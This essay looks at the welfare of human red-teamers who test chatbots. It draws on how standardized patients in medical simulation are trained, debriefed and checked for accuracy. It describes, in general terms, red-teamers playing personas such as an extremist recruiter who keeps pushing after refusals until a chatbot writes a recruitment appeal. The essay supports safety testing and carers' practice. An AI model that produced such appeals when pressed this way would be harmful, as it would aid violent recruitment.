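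Red-teamers' agreements are seldom public, so it is hard to tell how many restrict talk about working conditions. A nervous freelancer may assume that an agreement does so even when it doesn't. Company policy prevented some participants in *Worker Discretion Advised* from describing their tasks to the researchers, who had to use examples from earlier studies instead.

### Illustration: a one-page role agreement

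The agreement below is an invented example for a freelance red-teamer who will test whether a chatbot would help an extremist recruiter. Nobody has tried the agreement in practice, and its numbers are not safety thresholds.

| Subject | What the company and the red-teamer agree |
|---|---|
| Topic | The red-teamer will play an adult who wants help recruiting people to a violent movement. Before she accepts, the company tells her what kinds of output earlier testers saw and how often. |
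| Limits | The work involves text only, with no sexual violence and no child characters. The red-teamer can add limits at any time without giving a reason. |
| Maximum dose | She works for at most 45 minutes at a time, twice a day, four days a week. Reading and rating the output counts towards the limit. |
| Stop rule | She can end a session by writing "stop" to the team lead. The lead ends it if the model produces excluded material or if she rates her distress at 60 or more out of 100. Once she has recorded a fault, nobody asks her for a more extreme example. |
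| Pay | If she or the lead stops a session, the company pays for all of it. If she gives up the assignment, the company offers her other work at the same rate. |
| Reporting harm | She can report problems to a named person who does not assign work. This person contacts her the next day and again a week later. |
| Secrecy | She keeps prompts and faults confidential. She can talk to anyone about her hours, her pay and how the work affects her. |

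The 45-minute limit comes from Kim and colleagues, whose participants' experiences show that it isn't safe for everyone. Fourteen of the 20 would have liked more time, which is a good reason to set the limit beforehand. A red-teamer who has almost broken through a chatbot's defences will be tempted to continue even when she is tired. The six-hour weekly total is well below the 15 hours that the median red-teamer in AURA spent on harmful content, but no study shows that six hours is safe.

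In Kim and colleagues' study, all 20 participants knew they would receive full pay even if they stopped early. Nineteen worked to the end, and the other stopped ten minutes early. These were volunteers in a single session with researchers watching, so a company with thousands of anonymous freelancers should expect more abuse of the promise, such as people stopping after five minutes and collecting the full fee. It could start with a small team to find out how much the promise costs.

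The term about other work is the hardest to enforce, because a company can stop offering assignments without giving a reason. The person who receives the reports could keep a confidential list of everyone who has refused or stopped a role, and check every few months whether the people on it get fewer offers than their colleagues.

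## Do debriefing and de-roling protect role-players?

Nobody has shown that debriefing or de-roling protects role-players. Many SPs and actors say it helps to talk afterwards or to have a small ritual for leaving the role, and neither takes much time or money. But there seems to be no controlled study of de-roling, and the best-tested kind of debriefing, a single session soon after a trauma, has not prevented PTSD in trials. A company can reasonably offer red-teamers both, as long as it doesn't use either to justify longer hours or more disturbing material.

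### One word for three conversations

In medical simulation, "debriefing" usually means that students discuss their performance with the teacher who runs the session. In a red team, it often means a technical report on which prompts worked and how harmful the output was. Neither gives the role-player a chance to talk about what it was like to play the role.

An SP can therefore attend a debriefing without anyone asking how she is. Some facilitators invite her to join the students' discussion, as herself or still in character, so she has to remember the encounter well enough to comment on it. Written standards can also overlook the SP's needs. Persico, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Simulation Standard of Best Practice® Prebriefing*, tell staff to explain to learners what will happen, when the breaks are and that they can speak without fear. They list role-players, alongside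 equipment and manikins, among the things to introduce to learners. This is reasonable in a standard about learners, but a centre that plans its day from that checklist alone will schedule nothing for the SP. The ASPE standards do provide time for SPs to de-role or debrief.

Red-teamers can lose their own debriefing in the same way. Writing the technical report adds to their exposure because they have to reread the harmful output. A manager who sees "debrief" on the calendar may assume that someone is looking after the team, when the team only discusses prompts. It would help to give the role-player's conversation a different name and its own time, and to have someone who doesn't judge the findings lead it.

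### Preparing for the role

Good preparation might prevent some of the strain. *Pre-roling* (Iuul, Dieckmann and Bruun, 2026) offers a way for SPs and facilitators to prepare together. Iuul spent four months at a simulation centre in Copenhagen, where 38 medical students worked as SPs with a pool of about 100 facilitators. The SPs worked hard to guess what each facilitator wanted.

One SP played a patient whose student team forgot to bring oxygen when they moved her. When she needed it, they pretended to give her some. She didn't know whether the exercise was about packing the right equipment or coping with surprises, so she played along. The facilitator then criticized the students for forgetting the oxygen. If the SP had known the exercise was about equipment, she could have pretended to pass out and shown them why the oxygen mattered.

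The framework covers five aspects of a simulation: meaning, narrative, style, character and education. The first four come from the British actor Simon Callow, who held that the director is mainly responsible for a play's meaning, narrative and style, and that the actor is responsible for character. Iuul and colleagues gave the director's responsibilities to the facilitator and the actor's to the SP. They added education, which includes practical matters and the SP's wellbeing. The table has shortened versions of some of their questions, with a suggested version for red teams.

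| Aspect | Questions for an SP and a facilitator | Possible questions for a red-teamer and a team lead |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What is the most important thing for the students to learn? | What fault are we looking for, and who will act on it? |
| Narrative | What happened before the scene, and how should it unfold? | What has the persona already tried, and when does the session end? |
| Style | How fast should the case develop, and how much pressure should the students face? | How explicit can the requests be, and how hard should the persona push after a refusal? |
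| Character | Who is the person behind the patient, and how does she talk and react? | What does the persona want, and how does he write? |
| Education and care | Who does what, what signals will we use, and how does the SP feel about the role? | Who records the output, what signal stops the session, and how does the red-teamer feel about the role today? |

The facilitator leads on the first three aspects, and the SP leads on character. They agree on signals for changing or stopping the scene, such as a cough, a code word or a tug at the toe of a patient in bed. They can also plan any help the SP will need to leave the role. Once the scene starts, the facilitator should leave the character to the SP.

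The SPs in Copenhagen tended to play down the risk to themselves and worried more about spoiling the illusion, so a facilitator should ask about the SP's wellbeing instead of waiting for her to mention it. When the same pair repeats a scenario, Iuul and colleagues suggest a shorter version of the method, "re-roling", which is a quick check that the meaning, narrative and style are the same as last time. An SP who was fine last time may now be worn out, and this check could miss it, so the pair should also keep the question about how she feels.

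Clearly dividing responsibility might also ease red-teamers' guilt. If the lead has decided which harm to look for and how far to go, the red-teamer has not planned the cruelty alone. One red-teamer in AURA felt similar relief when using prompts someone else had written.

These benefits are still only plausible. SPs and course developers at the centre welcomed the framework, but the researchers did not measure whether SPs who used it felt better than those who didn't. The researchers also expect the framework to be less useful where the same people repeat the same scenarios, as some red teams do.

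### Ways to leave a role

Many de-roling techniques mark the end of a role with a physical act. K-State Today's *Student's research project looks at how de-roling may help actors* (2014) describes the work of Sally Bailey, who directs the drama therapy programme at Kansas State University. Actors might shake their arms and legs to let go of the character, or ceremonially hand a prop or piece of costume back to the director. They can also change into their own clothes and ask colleagues to call them by their own names.

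Where actors de-role and debrief also matters, according to a 2016 article by Bailey and Dickinson that Pendse and colleagues draw on. Using a separate room lets actors leave the place where they played the character. Bailey and Dickinson also suggest that actors think of the character as a friend, which makes it easier to tell the character's traits from their own. Few red-teamers would want to think of an abuser as a friend, so Pendse and colleagues propose that they imagine the malicious user as a separate person who works alongside them.

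SPs have their own ways of de-roling. In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* (Davies, Crawford and colleagues, 2025), 23 SPs in Adelaide discussed what newcomers should know. One compared the character to a coat that holds all the character's problems, which the actor hangs up before walking away. Another had played a scene about bad news 28 times, apparently in a single stretch of examinations, and did not find it taxing, because it drew on nothing personal. How much de-roling an SP needs may therefore depend on how she plays the part.

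Actors also have to calm down physically. In *The theatre actor's post-performance needs and the role of the cool-down*, Panoutsos (2021) distinguishes a cool-down from de-roling and debriefing. After a show, actors may be full of adrenaline, hungry and exhausted, and many go straight to a bar with colleagues or friends. Drama schools teach warm-ups but not cool-downs. A red-teamer who has sat at a desk for an hour may benefit more from a walk than from rest.

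### Debriefing without a facilitator

An SP who goes home after a hard role may have nobody to debrief her. NAMP's *Post-Role Self-Debrief*, a guide from the University of Alberta's SP programme, suggests what she can do on her own:

1. She can swap stories and laugh with others who played the same role, or phone a friend about something unrelated. She can also exercise, meditate or watch something light.
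2. Over the following days, she watches for signs that the role is still bothering her. These include irritability, low mood, trouble concentrating, replaying the scene and imagining the patient's symptoms.
3. If something lingers, she emails the SP office, which arranges to call her back.
4. Before she accepts a similar role, she plans how she will look after herself afterwards.

The first step sensibly includes both talking about the role and avoiding the subject, because people differ and nobody knows which works better. The guide's main weakness is that it relies on SPs to notice that something is wrong and ask for help, which the SPs in Copenhagen might have been slow to do. A programme that uses the guide should also contact SPs after difficult roles.

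In Adelaide, SPs recommended talking to other SPs when their usual techniques failed. One also praised a support officer who emailed a description of a difficult case beforehand and asked the SP to say if it was uncomfortable. The centre's SP coordinator was one of the researchers and helped run the discussions, so SPs may have withheld complaints about the support.

### How good is the evidence for de-roling?

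The evidence consists mostly of people's impressions. In 2013, Bailey taught de-roling to the cast of *columbinus*, a play about the Columbine school shooting. The director believed the techniques had helped the student actors, but she also credited the support they gave one another. A first-year student then interviewed six of the eight cast members and planned to compare their answers with those of actors who had not de-roled after similarly intense productions.

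Other projects are at an even earlier stage. Blidgen, Worth and Selmore, in *The Black Artists Way*, gave de-roling techniques to seven actors in a production of August Wilson's *Fences*, but the survey results they present predate the de-roling. The master's thesis *Roleing In & Out of Character* relies on the experience of one actor, who found it easier to separate from roles after a year of pre-roling. Panoutsos tried a cool-down with three theatre companies and judged it by interviewing the actors.

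Reviews haven't found stronger evidence. *In the Wings* (Arias, 2019) searched the literature on actors' mental health and found only one acting technique that explicitly aims to help actors leave a role. It recommends de-roling but says only that it "may" help. A TheatreArtLife guide (2024) says its advice comes from anecdotes and clinical experience because there were no formal research-based guidelines for getting out of character.

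Role-players' impressions are a poor guide to whether debriefing and de-roling work, because most role-players recover anyway. An actor who shakes out her limbs after every show and feels fine the next morning might have felt fine without it. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead in the same way, as research on debriefing after trauma shows. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) combined 21 studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work. In studies that only compared people before and after a debriefing, PTSD symptoms fell by an average of 1.78 standard deviations, a very large improvement. In the randomized trials, people who were debriefed did only 0.05 standard deviations better than those who were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

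SP programmes could test de-roling fairly cheaply by randomly assigning SPs to a five-minute de-roling routine or an ordinary five-minute break, then asking everyone the same questions that evening and a week later. In the Paris study, about one SP in five had symptoms that matched the role. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 20% to 10%, a trial would need about 200 SPs in each group. That is too many for most programmes, but a few large ones could run the trial together.

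### Trials of debriefing after trauma

Some employers know that "debriefing" has a bad reputation. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed the most widely used form in the 1980s for emergency crews. A mental health professional and a trained colleague lead the crew through seven phases in one group session, which lasts one to three hours and usually takes place within three days of a traumatic event. The crew members discuss what happened and how they reacted, and learn that such reactions are normal. Others then began to offer debriefing to individual victims of accidents and crimes.

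In a Cochrane review of 15 randomized trials, Rose and colleagues found no consistent evidence that a single debriefing session after trauma prevented PTSD. In two of the trials, one with burns patients and one with survivors of road accidents, people who received debriefing did worse. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence now advises against offering debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD.

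*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* (2026) covers two earlier reviews with 13 separate trials between them, and neither found that a single debriefing session prevented PTSD. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (2026) offers an explanation for possible harm. Most trauma survivors never develop PTSD, and many recover from early symptoms on their own, so making everyone go back over the event in detail may disturb a recovery that was already under way.

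Defenders of debriefing reasonably point out that in the two trials with bad results, the people who received debriefing had been more seriously injured to begin with. Once researchers adjusted for this, the harm disappeared in the burns trial and became only marginally significant in the other. They also note that some of the sessions were shorter than an hour, went into too much detail or had poorly trained leaders, and that the participants were individual victims instead of colleagues who knew each other.

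Stileman and Jones looked at workers for this reason, but found little evidence that debriefing helps. Across 17 studies with a comparison group, people who received debriefing were better off by 0.11 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. The single-session studies alone showed a small but statistically significant benefit of 0.19 standard deviations. Even that may be an overestimate, because small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published literature.

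One trial in their analysis involved 52 researchers who studied violence, and their exposure was probably closer to a red-teamer's than a firefighter's is. Those who received several debriefing sessions had worse symptoms than the others by 0.62 standard deviations. It was the only one of the 17 studies with a significantly harmful result. But the trial was small, and its margin of error runs from almost no difference to a very large one. Even if debriefing had no effect, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of 17 studies would show significant harm.

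None of this proves that a chat after work is harmful. Most red-teaming sessions aren't traumatic events, and a ten-minute conversation about feeling guilty or tense is very different from reviewing a fatal accident phase by phase. The trials also measured PTSD symptoms, so they don't show whether talking relieves guilt or makes a team friendlier. Workers sometimes value a debriefing that has no effect on their symptoms. Stileman and Jones mention a Public Health England review that included 12 studies in which symptoms did not change, and in half of them the participants still found the intervention helpful.

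The trials suggest some precautions. Talking should be voluntary, and whoever leads the conversation shouldn't press anyone to describe an image or repeat what a chatbot wrote. A red-teamer who has seen something horrifying needs practical help, a later check on how she is doing, and treatment if symptoms persist. Employers should not tell anyone that a group talk will protect them from PTSD.

### Colleagues and counsellors

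The nearest evidence on everyday support comes from content moderators. In a survey by Spence et al., cited in Pendse et al., moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those who had mental health services available. However, using those services was not significantly associated with lower distress.

This evidence doesn't justify replacing counselling with informal conversation between colleagues. People usually see a counsellor because they are distressed, so counselling could help a good deal and still leave its users no better off than colleagues who never needed it. The result for talking is also hard to interpret, because people who feel bad may withdraw from their colleagues, and a well-run team may have both lighter workloads and more conversation. To find out whether talking helps, a company could introduce paid peer sessions in a randomly chosen half of its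 teams and compare the two halves before extending the sessions to everyone.

Some moderators were also reluctant to use a counsellor because they feared that the counsellor would report them to their employer or be traumatized by their stories. Others wanted to leave work at work. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend support providers who are clearly separate from the employer, and journaling or behavioural exercises for people who don't want to describe what they have seen. Freelancers need the same access to support as employees. One moderator without adequate insurance had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

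Pendse and colleagues also suggest paying current and former red-teamers to support their peers. A peer knows what the work is like and is less likely than an outsider to be shocked that someone felt proud of a successful attack. But peer supporters would then hear about other people's bad days as well as having their own, so they need a limit on this work and someone to refer serious cases to.

### De-roling at a keyboard

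A remote red-teamer has no costume to return and may not have a separate room for work. She may play a stalker and message her sister on the same laptop. Pendse and colleagues propose digital boundaries, such as a separate computer profile and username for red-teaming and a different chat application for ordinary conversation. The separate profile can also help keep the extremist sites she reads for work from affecting the recommendations on her personal accounts.

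Journalists who handle violent footage have other habits that suit a desk job. Some imagine putting on a raincoat before they start, or picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. They also learn to recognise their own warning signs in behaviour, emotions, existential thinking and physical reactions. For a red-teamer, these might be drinking more, crying easily, doubting that the work does any good or sleeping badly. Content moderators shrink images and turn off the sound, and red-teamers who test image or video models could do the same while rating the output.

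A closing routine could combine several of these ideas. The red-teamer finishes her report, closes every window that contains the persona's words and logs out of the red-team account. She then sends a colleague a short message under her own name about something unrelated, stands up and leaves the room. There is no evidence that any of this helps red-teamers, but it takes five minutes and gives the session a definite end.

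Secrecy agreements may make people afraid to join a group discussion, so the employer should confirm in writing that they can discuss their feelings. A participant can say, "I was pleased when it worked, and then I felt sick about being pleased," without revealing anything about the fault they found. Participants should leave out prompts, the names of unreleased models and descriptions of the output. This protects the company's secrets and spares colleagues from picturing each other's worst material. Pendse and colleagues would like such groups to include red-teamers from different companies, which would also help freelancers who have no team.

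### Illustration: from pre-roling to the next day

Suppose a freelance red-teamer plays the extremist recruiter from home, under the role agreement in the previous section. The schedule below is invented and untested.

At 9:45 she calls the team lead. The lead explains that the developer wants to know whether the chatbot will write a personal appeal to a lonely adult, and that an engineer is waiting for the result. They agree that the persona will try a new approach after each refusal but won't ask for details of an attack. She describes how she plans to make him sound. The lead asks how she feels about playing him today and reminds her that she can write "stop" at any time. She slept well and is happy to go ahead.

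She logs into the red-team account at 10:00. Half an hour later the chatbot writes an appeal that she finds disturbingly good. She stops playing the recruiter, records how she obtained the text and rates its harmfulness. The lead thanks her and doesn't ask for a stronger version. By 10:45 she has reached her time limit, so she closes the windows, logs out, messages a friend about dinner and walks around the block.

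At 11:00 she joins two other red-teamers for a voluntary, paid 15-minute call. A peer supporter asks what the morning was like, but not what anyone found. She admits that she enjoyed being persuasive and wonders what that means about her. One colleague has felt the same, and the other prefers just to listen. Afterwards she rates her distress at 35 out of 100, below the agreed stopping point of 60, but she decides to do other work in the afternoon.

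The next morning, the person who handles reports of harm gets in touch with the red-teamer, who says that she slept badly and that phrases from the appeal kept coming back to her. The contact doesn't ask her to repeat them, but offers her a different assignment at the same rate, gives her the number of an independent counsellor and arranges to call again in a week. One bad night will probably pass without treatment. If the phrases are still keeping her awake at the next call, she should see the counsellor or a doctor, and the lead should give the recruiter persona to someone else or drop it.

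## How do standardized patient programs keep a portrayal accurate?

SP programmes keep a portrayal accurate by writing down what the patient says and shows, rehearsing it, and checking recordings. In several studies, trained SPs got about nine out of ten scripted details right. They were less consistent with one another, which can decide who passes an examination. In *The utilization of simulated patients for teaching and learning*, a study of pharmacy students and recent graduates, one student recalled an examination in which two SPs played the same patient with Parkinson's disease. One had an obvious tremor, but the other spoke very quietly and didn't act the tremor properly, and the students who met her couldn't tell what was wrong.

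### Writing the case

An SP's case begins with what the students should learn. In their standards, Lewis and colleagues tell SP educators to set measurable objectives, consult subject experts, and leave enough time to draft, review and edit the material. For a case about chest pain, a doctor might supply the diagnosis and physical findings, while the educator adds the patient's job, family and reason to be afraid.

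ASPE (2017) offers a template with spaces for the patient's medical history, home, money worries, typical meals and hopes for the visit. Educators describe the patient's emotional tone through things a student can see or hear, such as a worried face, little eye contact or terse speech, and note how these change during the encounter. The template also has a space for content warnings, so a standardized patient can find out about upsetting material before accepting the role.

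The template sorts the patient's facts by how hard the student has to work for them. ASPE gives the example of a patient whose roommate is also ill:

| When the SP reveals a fact | What happens with the roommate's illness |
|---|---|
| In the opening statement | The patient describes her own symptoms and doesn't mention the roommate. |
| After any open question, such as "Anything else going on?" | She mentions the roommate if they have similar symptoms, because this is already on her mind. |
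| When the student raises a related topic | If the roommate's symptoms are somewhat different, she mentions them when the student asks about her home life. |
| Only when the student asks directly | If she assumes the illnesses are unrelated, she mentions the roommate only when asked about contact with sick people. |

Facts that embarrass the patient also belong in the last row.

No script can cover every question a student might ask, so SPs also need rules for improvising. An SP who invents an aunt with breast cancer could send a student looking for the wrong disease. The educator can prevent this by telling the SP not to add relatives, or to say that everyone else in the family is alive and well. According to ASPE's template, a standardized patient improvises only when necessary and stays consistent with the case, while a simulated patient may add more.

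### Learning from real patients

An SP can reproduce a script perfectly even if the script is a stereotype, so rehearsal can't correct a case whose writer has misunderstood the patient's life. Lewis and colleagues therefore want cases to be based on authentic problems and to respect the people they represent, especially members of marginalized groups.

A portrayal risks being inaccurate because most people who write simulations are health professionals who haven't necessarily experienced the problem themselves. *Harnessing lived experience in health professions simulation-based education* (Molloy, Bonnamy and colleagues, 2025) points out that these writers have to guess how a patient would think, feel and respond. The standardized patient then fills the gaps with her own guesses.

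Molloy and colleagues found 45 studies in which people with relevant experience contributed to a simulation. In 31 of these studies, they contributed during its preparation. Some helped write the scenario and develop the patient's role, while others did much less. In one study, a person with a newly diagnosed melanoma let educators turn a picture of it into a transfer tattoo, but apparently did not otherwise help design the simulation. The reviewers rated only two of the 45 projects as full partnerships, in which educators and people with lived experience made all the main decisions together. The review excluded programmes that consulted nobody, so real patients probably have even less influence in medical simulation as a whole.

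The experience also has to match the case. The reviewers excluded a study in which people with mental illness played a patient in crisis, because it was unclear whether any of them had been through such a crisis. Similarly, a red team that asks one former extremist to check every extremist persona could be relying on experience that doesn't match some of those personas.

Real patients can advise on a portrayal or play the part themselves. Some educators let people with lived experience change the script to match their own histories, or gave them a few essential points and let them improvise the rest. This freedom suits teaching better than examinations. For examinations, patients could instead help write the case before the educator finalizes its details.

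It is less clear how much students gain when real illness informs an SP's portrayal. Ní Chianáin, Fallis and colleagues (2021), in *Nothing about me without me*, reviewed 37 articles on this practice and found that researchers rarely considered its effect on the learner. They also concluded that both patients and SPs may need support. Patients who only advise don't relive their illness in front of one student after another, but they may still find it painful to describe to a script writer.

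### Rehearsals and dry runs

Lewis and colleagues tell educators to discuss the patient's mood, symptoms and behaviour with the SP, then have her practise with specific feedback until she is ready. She also needs to practise responding to unexpected questions and behaviour. If several SPs will play the same patient, the educator has to compare their portrayals with one another as well as with the script. Training the SPs as a group or reviewing videos together can help.

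A dry run tests both the script and the SP before the case is used with real learners. If three SPs hesitate at the same question, the script probably lacks an answer. The educator is supposed to correct these faults before the first student arrives.

Programs differ greatly in how much they rehearse. In *Effectiveness of Simulation with a Standardized Patient*, a study of Moroccan nursing students, experienced standardized patients (SPs) rehearsed the case at least five times under supervision. In *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*, an American project on the treatment of cancer pain, SPs received 50 hours of training before visiting any doctors.

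In *Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness*, researchers in Jordan gave six SPs an eight-hour workshop, then had each one rehearse until they could give all the required information in the permitted order without revealing hidden facts too soon. This rule is better than a fixed number of hours because some people learn a role faster than others, but it can't guarantee that an SP will still be accurate after 50 performances. The American researchers kept checking their SPs throughout the study, aiming for at least 90% accuracy. They scored the SPs' tone of voice, emotion and signs of pain as well as the facts.

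### How accurate are trained SPs?

In *Examination of standardized patient performance*, one of the more reassuring studies, Erby, Roter and Biesecker (2011) randomly assigned 177 genetic counsellors to meet one of six SPs and analysed videotapes and transcripts of the sessions. The SPs presented 91% of the script items accurately in a prenatal case and 89% in a cancer case, and their performances changed only slightly over time.

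The six standardized patients (SPs) differed in accuracy, communication style and some aspects of the emotion they showed. Counsellors were assigned at random, so these differences are unlikely to have arisen because some SPs met more difficult counsellors. Yet all six seemed similarly realistic, so an educator who finds a patient believable still has to check the portrayal against the script.

An average accuracy of around 90% can also hide many small mistakes. Tamblyn's doctoral thesis at McGill University, *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence* (1989), studied examinations that medical schools in Manitoba and Illinois ran jointly. In 839 encounters, only 13 of the 89 SPs reproduced their case accurately. Related papers by Tamblyn's group found an average accuracy of 93.4%, according to *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and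 colleagues, 2014). The two results are compatible, because an SP who gets one detail in 20 wrong has a high score but still hasn't reproduced the case exactly.

Some of these mistakes may have helped the students. Tamblyn found that students' competence scores tended to be higher when the SPs were less accurate. Perhaps inaccurate SPs gave away facts that the students were supposed to ask for, although the correlation alone can't confirm this.

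In the work that Baig and colleagues summarize, SPs were least accurate at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth session, and got worse again after the seventh to tenth. This suggests that SPs need a practice run before the first student and a rest or a replacement later. Baig and colleagues found no such drift in their own study, but they assessed only six performances per SP, so they could easily have missed a modest change.

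Their study took place at an examination in Alberta for doctors who had trained abroad. Four standardized patients (SPs) played each of four patients, and two more played one of the patients at another location. Physicians then compared the recordings with the training guidelines. The SPs' words matched the guidelines well for most items, but their facial expressions often didn't.

In one case, four SPs each played a woman worried about her father's failing memory. All four cried once or twice during silences in every recording. But when they answered questions about the father's memory, the physicians found their facial expressions appropriate in all six recordings of two SPs, five recordings of the third and none of the fourth. Poor camera angles may explain some of this difference. Still, an SP can rehearse crying once or twice during a silence, while "look appropriate" doesn't specify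 an expression for her to practice.

Baig and colleagues also report overall accuracy scores of between 42% and 89%. These totals are unreliable and less informative than the scores for individual items, so they are less alarming than they look next to the results from genetic counselling. In the case about the father, five of the nine items record whether the SP gave away information without being asked, and the researchers added every "yes" to the accuracy score. An SP who correctly kept quiet could therefore get at most 24 of the 54 points, while one who revealed everything could get all 54.

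### Unannounced visits to real clinics

Students in an examination know that the patient is acting, so they can overlook a weak performance. An unannounced SP has to be more convincing because she visits a real clinic or pharmacy posing as an ordinary patient. Researchers record the detection rate, which is the share of visits in which the staff realize that she isn't a real patient.

In the American cancer pain study, researchers tried out the roles on clinicians who didn't know the study's hypotheses, and looked for anything that might make a doctor suspicious. In the Jordanian study, each SP made 64 visits. The researchers chose SPs whom the pharmacy staff had never met and trained them in what to do if someone recognized them.

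A low detection rate shows that an SP is believable, but not that she followed the script. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves, so an SP can leave out an important symptom and still seem genuine. Clinicians can also detect an SP for reasons unrelated to her acting, such as when the clinic can't find her medical records. Clinicians who have been warned to expect SPs may suspect real patients too. Researchers should count these false alarms, because a doctor who suspects everyone will "detect" every SP.

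### Performing and observing at once

An SP who is inventing an answer has less attention left for the student's posture or tone of voice, which she may have to assess afterwards. In 2013, Newlin-Canzone and colleagues reported that SPs can observe less while improvising. In *Standardized Patient Encounters*, Turner, Scerbo and colleagues note that few studies have explored how such mental demands affect SPs' assessments.

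A detailed script can therefore make an SP a better observer as well as a more consistent patient. If the session calls for a lot of improvisation, the programme could have someone else complete the checklist from a video. Red-teamers improvise constantly, but they can finish playing the persona before judging the chatbot's answers, because the text stays on the screen.

### Questionnaires that score a portrayal

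Programmes can score their SPs with many different questionnaires and checklists, but few of these are well tested. *Assessment of simulated participant professional performance in health professional education* (León-Ariza, Ríos-Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies, published up to April 2025, that contained information on how to assess SPs. Three-quarters of the studies were mainly about something else. The review gives inconsistent figures for how many of the tools had been validated, ranging from about a quarter to a half. It found no validated tool designed to follow an SP's performance over time, which a programme would need in order to detect drift.

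One of the newest tools is the Lisbon Assessment of Simulated Patients. Oom, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the performance of simulated patients*, wanted something shorter than the existing Maastricht and Nijmegen questionnaires, which have 20 and 28 items. Theirs has ten, each rated from 1 to 5. Six are about the feedback that the SP gives the student, and four are about the role-play:

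- The SP's appearance fits the role.
- The SP might be a real patient.
- The SP simulates physical complaints authentically.
- The SP challenges or tests the student.

The researchers analysed 629 questionnaires that students and tutors completed about 25 standardized patients (SPs). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items correlate, was 0.82 for the whole questionnaire, which is usually considered good. Separate scores for role-play and feedback are useful because an SP may act well but give vague feedback.

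However, a high alpha doesn't show that two people would give the same SP similar scores. The ratings were anonymous, and the researchers couldn't separate the students' from the tutors'. The average role-play score was 4.71 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish a good SP from an excellent one. More importantly, none of the items measures whether the SP followed the script. A student who doesn't know what the patient was supposed to hide can't tell that the SP revealed it too early, and may give her full marks for being convincing.

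In *A study on the standard setting, validity, and reliability*, Gonullu, Dogan and colleagues (2023) developed another scale for students and sought a cut-off score for it. A cut-off can help an educator decide who needs more training, but a student questionnaire can't replace comparing a recording with the script.

### Cohen's kappa

Someone has to make that comparison, and two raters may disagree about what they see. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of items on which they give the same answer. Suppose two raters check 50 items in a recording and mark each one as correct or incorrect:

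| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 7 | 50 |

The raters agree on 44 of the 50 items, or 88%. But both of them mark most items as correct, so they would often agree even if they weren't paying attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

1. Each rater marks 43 of 50 items as correct, or 86%, and 14% as incorrect.
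2. If they handed out these marks at random, both would say "correct" on 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0% of the items and "incorrect" on 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0%. They would therefore agree on about 76% by chance.
3. The raters did better than chance by 88 − 76 = 12 percentage points. The most they could have gained was 100 − 76 = 24 points.
4. Kappa is the first of these figures divided by the other, or about 0.50.

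A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. León-Ariza and colleagues, who used kappa to check their own selection of studies, treated values above 0.6 as substantial. The raters in the example fall short of that. In the table, they marked ten items as incorrect between them but agreed on only four. An educator who wants to correct an SP's mistakes would get quite different lists from the two raters.

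Kappa also depends on how common the mistakes are. If both raters had marked 22 items correct and 22 incorrect, and disagreed on the other six, three in each direction, they would still have agreed on 88% of the items, but kappa would have been 0.76. It is therefore best to report the percentage, kappa and the table together. The same problem arises whenever one answer is rare, for instance when two people judge a large set of chatbot replies and only a few are harmful.

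In the Jordanian study, two raters scored 36 recorded practice encounters. Depending on the item, they agreed on 88.9% to 97.2% of the encounters, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.95. This is strong agreement, but both raters could still have been wrong if they misunderstood the script in the same way.

### Does an SP have to feel the patient's emotions?

Baig and colleagues used checklists that score only what an observer can see and hear. An SP who cries at the right moment gets the same mark whether or not she feels sad. This seems right for an examination, because the student can respond only to what the patient shows.

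Feeling the emotion may still help, because real sadness may change an SP's face in small ways that nobody could write into a script, and faces were the least consistent part of the performances in Alberta. But feelings are hard to repeat on demand. An SP who relies on real grief may be overwhelmed in front of the first student and too drained to feel it in front of the eighth, so the two students would see believable but different portrayals.

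Feeling the emotion can also be harder on the SP, as it was for the woman in Adelaide who drew on something too personal. Showing an emotion without feeling it may be tiring too, since it takes effort to look worried all day. *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting*, a review, describes a study in which SPs played the parents or grandparents of a child with delayed speech. Fatigue from the heavy emotional work made their performances less reliable, but it is unclear how much of the emotion they felt.

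No study seems to have directly compared SPs who feel a patient's distress with SPs who only display it. Until one does, it makes sense for educators to start with visible signs, such as when to look away, how long to pause and when to let the voice break. An SP who prefers to work from her own feelings can still do so, but the educator shouldn't require it.

Red-teamers who type their messages have even less reason to feel what the persona feels. A chatbot receives only the words, so a stalker's anger has to show in his vocabulary, his demands and how he reacts to a refusal. The red-teamer can plan all of these without trying to become angry. Writing them may upset her anyway, but her distress doesn't make the portrayal more accurate.

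## Do those methods produce better red-teaming and adversarial data?

Some SP methods probably do produce better data, though nobody seems to have tested them in a red team. Studies of human red-teamers suggest that written instructions can steer them towards particular harms without narrowing the search much. A word-for-word script would be too restrictive, because a red team needs the variety that an examination has to remove. People may also find more faults when they feel well, but no one has measured this.

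### When a red team needs repetition

Examinations need standardized patients who all behave the same way, but 20 red-teamers following one script would give the developer only one attack. The developer could then train the model to refuse that wording without fixing the underlying fault. The script would also fail as soon as the chatbot gave an answer the scriptwriter hadn't expected, whereas a real user would adapt.

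Repeating an attack is still useful because a chatbot doesn't always answer the same message the same way. A single attempt will usually miss a fault that appears one time in 20, while 20 attempts have a 64% chance of exposing it. Repetition is also the simplest way to check whether a repair has worked.

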